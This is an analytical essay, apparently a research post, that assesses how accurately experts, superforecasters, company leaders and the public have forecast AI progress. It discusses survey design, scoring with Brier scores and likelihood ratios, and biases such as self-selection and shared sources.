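These motives do not show that the forecasts are insincere. By Amodei's account, he and his co-founders noticed in 2019 that models improved steadily with more data and computing power, and they left OpenAI to start Anthropic at the end of 2020. His optimism came before the company, so it can't be only a way to sell the company.

People can also profit from predicting less change. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea of AI fully replacing radiologists "didn't really make sense to begin with". Chang's company sells AI tools to radiologists, who are unlikely to buy from someone who says they will soon be out of work. Marcus has written a book about the failings of the AI industry and would find it awkward to say the industry was right. If we know someone's interests, we can tell which way their forecast might lean, but not by how much.

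### Why scorecards cannot rank groups

AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". On 15 August 2026 it listed 12 predictions, of which five were settled, with one hit and four misses. Even if those five were a random sample of experts' predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' success rate would run from about 1% to 72%.

Several of the verdicts are debatable, and changing just one would double the success rate to 40%. For example, the site graded Hinton on the number of radiologists, which he had not forecast. Two AI models check the site's verdicts, but this does not guard against a grading rule that doesn't match what the forecaster said.

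Even the one hit is not very impressive, because the forecaster thought the event would probably not happen. The site credits the hit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, who bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at over 16% and Christiano at under 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but if he had said exactly 16%, his Brier score would have been 0.71.

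Lists of dated AI predictions depend on what their compilers choose to include. The website Boys Who Cried AI has a heading in its entry on Hinton for why the prediction "is considered incorrect", a format poorly suited to predictions that came true. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) follows Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, all known for taking rapid AI progress seriously. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it graded had overestimated AI, but it describes them as a "convenience sample" and warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

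A longer list does not solve the problem if forecasters choose their own questions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 (48%) as hits. This is more than twice AI Forecast Ledger's rate, but it doesn't show that its forecasters are better than Hinton or Amodei, because they answered different questions and graded themselves. The report acknowledges that it could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Its total also depends on the mix of subjects. With half credit for partial hits, it scored 75% on products and companies but 38% on investment and on geopolitics.

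None of these lists includes laypeople's predictions on the same questions. Nobody asked a sample of the public in 2016 whether AI would soon read scans better than radiologists, or in 2024 whether it would be smarter than any person within a year. Laypeople might have done worse than Hinton and Musk, since the news readers in Walsh's survey expected human-level AI more than 20 years earlier than AI researchers did.

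Carlini avoided some of these flaws by giving everyone the same 30 questions about 2027 and 2030 and asking for ranges instead of a yes or no. Topics include unemployment, the value of AI companies and whether people will be able to buy a robot that does laundry. He found overconfidence both in people who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and in those who thought language models would never be useful. But his respondents were readers of his website, and the first deadline has not yet passed.

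## Panels of experts, superforecasters and the public since late 2024

Almost every month since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions about AI, each tied to a specific date. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the first project to do this regularly with all three groups. When the institute published its first results in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists see the rules for judging each outcome before they answer, and they can win prizes for accurate forecasts.

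Most of the questions are about 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few have reached their deadlines. However, AI has already passed some of the panel's forecasts for 2030.

### How the institute recruited each group

The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues found the computer scientists mainly through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and the policy researchers at organisations such as Brookings and RAND. Only the computer scientists and company employees, 45% of the total, research or build AI for a living.

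This mixture matters less than it might, because the four types of expert gave similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20. But each type had only about 60 to 120 members, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences.

About 4,000 experts were on the institute's lists, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey. The rest of the panel came from other sources, including recommendations by people already invited. Of the experts who responded, 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited.

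The institute corrected for these imbalances by giving less weight to over-represented people, and the results barely changed. But weighting can correct only for measured characteristics. If the laboratory employees who ignored the invitation expect faster progress than the colleagues who accepted it, the panel's forecasts will still understate how fast laboratory employees as a whole expect progress to be.

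Recruiting superforecasters was much easier. The institute invited 67 through Good Judgment, and 60 took part.

For the public sample, the institute first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies. It then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school. It weights the answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party to match the US population. But most Americans have never spent several weeks on a research project, so the panel's public participants are probably more careful than the people who answer an ordinary opinion poll.

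The institute also knew how accurately some of these people had forecast in other studies, and used this to check whether careless or confused answers explained the public's forecasts. Neither the more accurate forecasters nor the less accurate ones consistently expected more AI progress.

The three groups differ in pay and effort. Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. Yet superforecasters spend about twice as long on a survey as experts do, and 47% of their written explanations run to more than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may partly explain why.

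### The question misreported as a probability

One of the panel's first questions described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional human help. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

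On average, experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, compared it to an election, where someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

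A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The most likely share choosing it is then 10%, while the average over both possibilities is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. She could reasonably answer either 10% or 26%, even though her own probability of rapid progress is 20%.

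The institute corrected the wording in its paper and its announcement, but it is still unclear how panelists understood the question, and some may have given their own probability of rapid progress. The answers roughly indicate which group expected more progress, but not how likely anyone thought the rapid scenario was. The panel's 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because panelists give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

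### What each group expected

These were some of the forecasts from the 2025 surveys. The scenario figures are averages and the others are medians:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres, 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts | 83 gigawatts |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
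| Panelists who will choose the rapid scenario, 2030 | 23% | 14% | 26% |

The data centre figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and the others from Murphy and colleagues.

The public usually expected slower progress than the experts did, whereas surveys in the late 2010s had found the opposite. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher number clearly meant more progress. The public's forecast was lower in 71% of them and higher in 21%. One of the exceptions was the share of new drug sales in 2027 that would come from AI-discovered drugs, which the public put at 2.5% and the experts at 1.6%. For 2040, the public's forecast of that share was much lower than the experts'.

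Superforecasters were closer to the experts than the public was. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, lower in 26% and higher in 4%. But the panel has far fewer superforecasters than members of the public, so a difference of the same size is harder to detect for superforecasters.

The groups' forecasts also overlapped a great deal, so a person's group is a weak guide to what they expect. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would expect more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time.

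### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

The clearest comparison between experts and the public is on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When the panel answered in mid-2025, the best AI score was 19%, according to the survey. The median expert expected the best score to be 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, it had reached 94% by September 2026.

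The panel's question is about the highest score achieved by the deadline, so the result is very unlikely to fall. The experts' median will be 19 to 25 points too low, and the public's will be 44 to 50 points too low. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030.

Such comparisons can easily go wrong, as Todd's own forecast shows. He joined the panel in August 2025 and writes that he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He probably means the end of 2025, because the panel asked about 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The best score was also already 29% in August 2025, and someone who expected faster progress than most is unlikely to have predicted a rise of only three points in 16 months. The score at the end of 2025 was 40%, so on this reading his forecast was 8 points too low, not 62.

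Experts badly underestimated AI progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the best score at the end of 2025.

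However, a commenter on the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. Going from one problem to five is a large percentage increase, but on such a short test a model could solve a few more problems by luck. The forecasts were still too low, because the question counts the best score, but the size of the miss exaggerates how much AI had improved. The miss also doesn't help to rank the three groups, since even Todd's forecast of 23%, well above the average for all three, was too low.

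Experts, superforecasters and the public also largely agreed about the Millennium Prize Problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI published its solution in September 2026, about a year after the survey. If the institute counts it, a forecast of 10% by 2027 from any group will have a Brier score of 0.81.

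These forecasts could still score well because of the deadline. Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities noted that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize. The only prize awarded so far took more than seven years. If the institute waits for the award, the earliest possible date is September 2028, and a forecast of 10% by 2027 will score 0.01. Those panelists would then score well because they were right about the prize's rules, even though they were wrong about AI.

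Panelists cited different authorities to explain their forecasts. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were "close to solving" a problem, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. He expected this to take a year or a year and a half. One expert who gave a low probability instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems and awards the prizes. In June 2025 he had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Navier–Stokes was solved 20 months after Hassabis spoke, though by a rival company. In this case, Hassabis, despite having something to sell, was a better guide than the institute's president.

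Forecasts about the use of AI were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work in the US by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

The second of these errors may be partly due to the survey, which stated that AI had assisted with 2% of work hours in late 2024. The economists who produced that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised measure, AI's share of work hours grew by about 40%, and panelists, who had expected it to double, overestimated the growth even though they underestimated the level.

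### How superforecasters became faster than experts

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected much less of AI than experts did, and the panel's first surveys found a weaker version of the same pattern. By 2026, superforecasters were giving earlier dates on some important questions. These are the median years from three surveys:

| Event | Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
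|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 4th | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| AI forecasts better than superforecasters on ForecastBench | 5th | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 8th | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The fourth survey took place in late 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026. In the eighth, superforecasters also gave the slightly earlier median date for AGI.

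The ForecastBench date is weak evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds about AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling them bullish because of it. Many of them thought the test's design made an early victory for AI more likely. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, while AI developers can make several attempts. Superforecasters had taken part in the test, so as a group they may have known more about its flaws than others did.

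A question that the institute asked twice gives better evidence. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated the impact that AI would have on society by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared only people who had answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership cannot explain the results:

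| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups halved. In mid-2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to be a technology of the decade, but by spring 2026 they most often expected it to be a technology of the century. They still expected slightly less impact than experts, even though they gave earlier dates for AI capabilities. These views are consistent if they expect society to be slow to adopt those capabilities.

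The superforecasters' earlier forecasts had been further off, so their larger change does not prove that they learn faster. But they did respond more than the other groups after seeing AI exceed many forecasts. Tetlock's foxes had likewise changed their minds more readily than his hedgehogs.

Early signs suggest that the change made them more accurate, but this is not yet certain. The eight-hour question uses the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that AI can complete at a set success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were similar, at 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR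 reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

All three groups therefore probably forecast too low, by almost the same amount. If the horizon is six hours at the end of 2026, as Todd predicted, the superforecasters' forecast will have been closer than the experts' by a tenth of an hour, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

The dates for eight-hour tasks differ much more. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. The superforecasters' date, the middle of 2028, allows about 11 months for each doubling. The experts' date, the middle of 2030, allows 21 months, and the public's, the middle of 2037, allows more than four and a half years. In November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The 27-hour figure is for 50%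 success, so it does not settle the panel's question, but it suggests that even the superforecasters' date is too late. If so, the experts' date is further off and the public's much further.

### A survey of people who expected rapid progress

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest began a survey asking people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. It received 421 responses, which Epoch AI analysed, and the outcomes of the 2025 forecasts are now all known. Respondents came through AI Digest's monthly newsletter and social media. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which made them much more confident of rapid progress than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

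Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good overall:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

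A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert. The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high for SWE-bench and 20 points too low for Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close", but later revised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error to nearly 13 points.

Two of the good results deserve some caution. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, so people who answered late had much less of the rise left to predict. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the benchmark's seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. Some respondents also seem not to have looked closely at the benchmark, since they predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the highest Epoch AI thinks possible.

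Even so, the AI Digest respondents' FrontierMath forecast compares well with the panel's. Todd answered months later than they did and expected more progress than most of the panel, but if his 32% was for the end of 2025, he was less accurate than the median respondent. On this one benchmark, the comparison favours young AI enthusiasts over the panel's more eminent experts. The enthusiasts may have understood the technology better, or they may have expected rapid progress everywhere and been right in the areas where it happened.

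Their other forecasts were more mixed. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would still give only $19.2 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

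Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to show much, but skill at predicting benchmark scores evidently did not guarantee good forecasts of what the scores would lead to.

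Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher forecasts for the benchmarks. Those with later timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of benchmark results can't settle the disagreement over timelines. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because some of them doubt that high benchmark scores bring it much closer.

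A few experienced forecasters did well individually. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. Their results suggest that practice at forecasting AI helps. But Epoch AI named them as examples, so other experienced forecasters may have finished much lower.

### Does the panel support Todd's ranking?

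In October 2026, Todd ranked the groups by how well they had predicted the previous 18 months. He put company leaders first, AI experts second, and superforecasters and the public last. Evidence from the panel supports some parts of this ranking much better than others.

The panel can't show whether company leaders were the most accurate, because it has no separate forecasts from them. Murphy and colleagues say they cannot directly compare the leaders' public claims with the panel's questions. Hassabis's remark about Navier–Stokes favours the leaders, but it is only one statement, and Musk made failed predictions at about the same time.

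The leaders may also do worse on questions about jobs. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In August, Musk endorsed a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, less than the 6.8% that recent trends implied. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment. If that continues, the experts will have been closer than the leaders on jobs, though not on what AI could do.

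The panel is good evidence that experts forecast AI progress better than the public. Experts were much closer on FrontierMath, and their predicted date for eight-hour tasks looks less wrong than the public's. They also expected more progress in most of the 68 forecasts, which has helped them while AI has kept exceeding expectations.

The evidence gives only weak support for ranking experts above superforecasters. The experts' higher forecasts in 2025 probably gave them a small lead, and the 2022 tournament also favors experts. But the two groups largely agreed about the Millennium Prize Problems, and their forecasts for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 were almost identical. Todd's revenue example can't be used to compare them, because he quotes only the superforecasters' forecast. On the longer-term question about eight-hour tasks, the superforecasters' forecasts now look more accurate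 than the experts'.

Answers to that question also suggest that superforecasters should no longer be grouped with the public. In 2025 they sometimes expected less progress than the public did, as with driverless cars. By spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks nine years sooner than the public did.

Todd was also scoring forecasts that included his own. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the conclusion that almost everyone had underestimated AI favors his earlier view. But he acknowledges his own errors, and counts two of his five formal forecasts as misses because they were much too slow. He gave a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027, even lower than the median expert's 10%. He also admits that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

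A more serious problem, which also affected the milestones in AI Impacts' surveys, is that a forecast can be proved too slow before its deadline, but not too fast. The experts' FrontierMath forecast has already proved too slow, but nobody can show until 2030 that their forecast for driverless cars is too high. Todd's scoring was therefore more likely to catch forecasts that were too slow than ones that were too fast. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions ended in 2025. Its respondents' forecasts were too low for revenue and two of the five benchmarks, but too high for SWE-bench and public concern.

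## What a comparison of track records can establish

AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to all four of the AI results that have come in from the 2022 tournament. This would show that AI experts also have a better idea of when human-level AI will arrive only if four results are enough to tell the groups apart, the experts did better because of what they knew, and skill at forecasting two or three years ahead extends to forecasting decades ahead.

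### How much four results are worth

The likelihood ratio, which is the probability one group gave a result divided by the probability the other group gave it, can be used to measure how strongly the result favours the first group's probabilities over the second's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts gave the MATH result a 21.4% chance and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%, so the ratio is 2.3. The ratios for the other results are 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad gold medal.

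Suppose a reader starts out undecided about whose probabilities to trust. After the MATH result, the odds are 2.3 to one in favour of the experts, which is a probability of about 70%. If the four questions are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 65, and the reader should be more than 98% sure that the experts' probabilities were better.

The four questions were far from independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved. Suppose there are only two possible futures, a fast one in which each of the four results has an 80% chance of happening and a slow one in which each has a 5% chance. Suppose also that experts think the fast future is 25% likely and superforecasters think it is 6% likely. Experts would then give each result about a 24% chance and superforecasters 9.5%, both close to the averages in the tournament.

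Each result in this example has a ratio of 2.5, but the four results are not independent. Once the first has made the fast future likely, the other three add little evidence. The experts put the chance of all four happening together at about 10%, and the superforecasters put it at about 2.5%, a ratio of 4.2. Four independent results would give a ratio of 39. An undecided reader should therefore end up about 81% sure, rather than the 98% that independent results would justify.

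AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically. Tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as tests of the same kind (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large factor behind the scores and a second that is barely distinguishable from noise.

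Part of this correlation exists because the models came out years apart, and a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. That hardly matters here, since the tournament's participants had to predict that general improvement. A better objection is that forecasters can still make different errors on different tests. In the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents overestimated how well AI would repair software and underestimated how well it would do at computer security. Four results are therefore worth more than one, but the real ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

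Tests of AI forecasters have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions asked in September 2024 about American politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who would win the presidential election. Suppose that the two candidates are equally likely to win and that ten questions depend entirely on the winner. A forecaster who says 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens (lower is better). One who treats a candidate's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1. That forecaster's average score is 0.5, twice as bad, but they have an even chance of beating the first forecaster on these ten questions.

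Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts each time. The tournament's questions about 2030 will be a weaker second test than they seem, because participants answered them in the same months of 2022 as the questions with earlier deadlines, and with the same expectations about language models. The institute's panel is a better second test, since its members made new forecasts from 2025 onwards. On that panel, the experts' lead over the superforecasters was small, and on some questions the superforecasters now look more accurate.

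### Insight or a lean towards fast change

Optimistic forecasts also get better ratios here, since a group that had expected perfect scores on every test would have done even better than the experts. This does not make the comparison unfair, because both groups' forecasts were too low. But we can't tell from the ratios whether the experts understood language models or would have expected rapid progress from any technology they worked on.

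Comparing a fast period with a slow one can separate these explanations. Suppose that ten technologies each have a milestone to reach. An enthusiast gives every milestone an 80% chance, and a doubter gives every one a 20% chance. A third forecaster can tell them apart, and gives 80% to the ones that will succeed and 20% to the rest. These are their Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Eight of ten succeed | Two of ten succeed |
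|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Doubter | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Can tell them apart | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the fast period, the enthusiast easily beats the doubter and is also perfectly calibrated. Someone who saw only that period could mistake the enthusiast for an expert.

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may indicate poor judgement. According to NYU Stern's summary, extreme events are rare, so people who consider all the information seldom predict them. People who overreact to one sign predict them more often, and so make up a large share of those who get one right.

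Denrell and Fang supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. One economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected low inflation. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Sohn credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

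This is a good reason not to trust someone on the basis of one striking success, such as Hassabis's remark about the Navier–Stokes problem. It applies less to the tournament's experts, who were not especially bold. They gave the four AI results an average chance of about one in four.

The tournament's climate questions come closest to a slow period. Both groups expected too much progress on them, and the experts were further off. This pattern would result from a tendency to expect fast change, not from an ability to tell fast-moving technologies from slow ones. However, the AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so this is only weak evidence about why the AI experts did well.

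AI experts' forecasts for parts of AI that moved slowly would be more informative. The 2016 survey of AI researchers covered tasks where progress was fast and tasks where it was slow, and the researchers' errors were less one-sided than if they had leaned strongly in one direction. Alexander found only one task, the video game Angry Birds, on which they had been 90% sure and wrong.

The 2022 survey results are harder to explain by a constant tendency to expect fast change, because the researchers expected far too little change. But the results are also poor evidence of insight, since the researchers were bad at judging which tasks AI would master first. The survey covered AI researchers in general. The tournament's experts, many of whom had worked on existential risk, may have been better or worse at that judgement.

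### From next year's benchmarks to human-level AI

Skill at forecasting benchmarks might not help in forecasting when human-level AI will arrive. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about superforecasters, who earned their reputation by forecasting near-term events and may be worse at forecasting distant and radically new ones.

In the 2025 survey, respondents with early and late timelines did about equally well on the benchmark questions. Their average scores differed by only 0.07, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time. These short-term forecasting results therefore give almost no basis for choosing between early and late timelines.

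Epoch AI gives the example of two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, expected AGI by around 2031, while Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, argued that it was several decades away. They differed largely over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI.

Forecasting skill can also fail to carry over from one subject to another within the same year. Some respondents gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The ranges contained it 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for AI companies' revenue. Human-level AI would affect the economy as well as test scores, so a forecaster who is reliable on benchmarks may still be overconfident about when it will arrive.

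A benchmark also has a published score, whereas human-level AI has no agreed definition. But agreeing on a definition would not remove all disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

Individual groups have trouble giving consistent answers even when the definition is precise. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave a median 15% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy was more than 15% larger than in any previous year. In the same survey, they gave only a 5% chance of growth that fast by 2100. The chance by 2070 can't be higher than the chance by 2100, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Superforecasters made the same mistake on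 a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Readers can't use a group's good record on benchmarks to decide which of its two contradictory answers to believe.

### Late dates that nobody can score yet

Predictions with late dates can go a long time without being counted as failures, so a comparison of settled predictions can favor the less accurate forecasters. Suppose that in 2016 five forecasters said that machines would outperform people at a certain job in 2021, and five others said 2061. If it has not happened by 2026, the settled predictions will include five failures, all from the first group. If the machines then succeed in 2030, the first group will have been nine years too early and the second 31 years too late.

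If everyone gives the probability that an event will happen by a set year, forecasters who expect it later can be scored too, but we may still learn little from their scores. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or 1.09 to one, if he doesn't, which is almost no evidence.

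The forecasts for 2050 would provide weaker evidence after 28 years than the MMLU result did after two. The experts gave a probability of 46% and the superforecasters gave 20.5%, so a yes would favour the experts by 2.2 to one, and a no would favour the superforecasters by 1.5 to one.

The tournament's question about the date of advanced AI has a similar limitation. The experts' median range, meant to have a 90% chance of containing the date, was 2029 to 2100, and the superforecasters' was 2035 to 2120, so any date between 2035 and 2100 would fall inside both. An arrival in 2050 would be closer to the experts' median of 2046, and one in 2056 would be closer to the superforecasters' median of 2060, but neither would surprise either group.

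### Borrowed opinions and self-selected experts

Superforecasters read what experts write, which makes it harder to compare the two groups' forecasts. Hadshar quotes one tournament team that cited AI Impacts' survey of researchers, the forecasts on Metaculus and the work of Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated when there would be enough computing power for transformative AI. The team thought it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question. It also cited probabilities from the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who had drawn on expert surveys and Cotra's model, so the team encountered some opinions more than once.

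When superforecasters borrow experts' views, the two groups look more alike than they are. If superforecasters would say 10% on their own and experts say 50%, superforecasters who meet the experts halfway will say 30%, halving the gap. If the groups then tie in accuracy, the superforecasters may have done well only because experts published their views. AI forecasters can likewise look up human predictions, so Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much the AI forecasters improve on the human crowd. Organisers could do the same with people by showing superforecasters the experts' median and scoring how much they improve on it.

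The superforecasters borrowed from the experts only to a limited extent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. That finding is mainly about catastrophic risks, and superforecasters did raise their MATH forecasts considerably. But some teams read the experts and decided against following them. One wrote that the record of AI experts and enthusiasts showed "extreme optimism" and that readers should discount their predictions.

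Agreement between forecasts is also weaker evidence when forecasters borrow from each other. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that the signal is stronger because these methods are independent. But if people who trade on the markets read the surveys and the models, the methods are only partly independent, and their agreement adds little evidence where they repeat the same opinion.

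Optimists are more likely to enter the field, which can also affect scores. AI Impacts considers this one of only two substantial biases in AI predictions, along with publication bias. An optimist who took up AI research in 2015 would have scored better in a period of fast progress even without learning anything on the job. Some experts may have entered the field because they correctly saw that it was about to advance, but a comparison of scores can't separate them from those who were simply hopeful.

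Finally, the experts who take part may differ from those who decline. Suppose 15% of researchers answer a survey, as in 2023, and give some result a 25% chance, but those who declined would have given it 10%. The average for the whole profession would be 0.15 × 25% + 0.85 × 10%, or about 12%. If the result then happened, the respondents would look far better informed than superforecasters who said 10%, although the profession as a whole barely differed from the superforecasters. Those who declined could also have been more optimistic than the respondents, in which case the survey would understate what experts expected.

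### Whether choosing the right trend is insight

Defenders of experts can fairly answer much of this by saying that expecting fast progress in AI was itself the insight. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on AI Impacts' first survey, gives an early version of the argument. Single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but over longer periods progress has been remarkably regular in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, as well as in parts of AI such as game playing and computer vision. AI experts could use such trends in their forecasts. An expert who expects AI to improve quickly because of these trends has a good reason for the forecast, even if someone with a lucky bias toward fast progress would make the same one.

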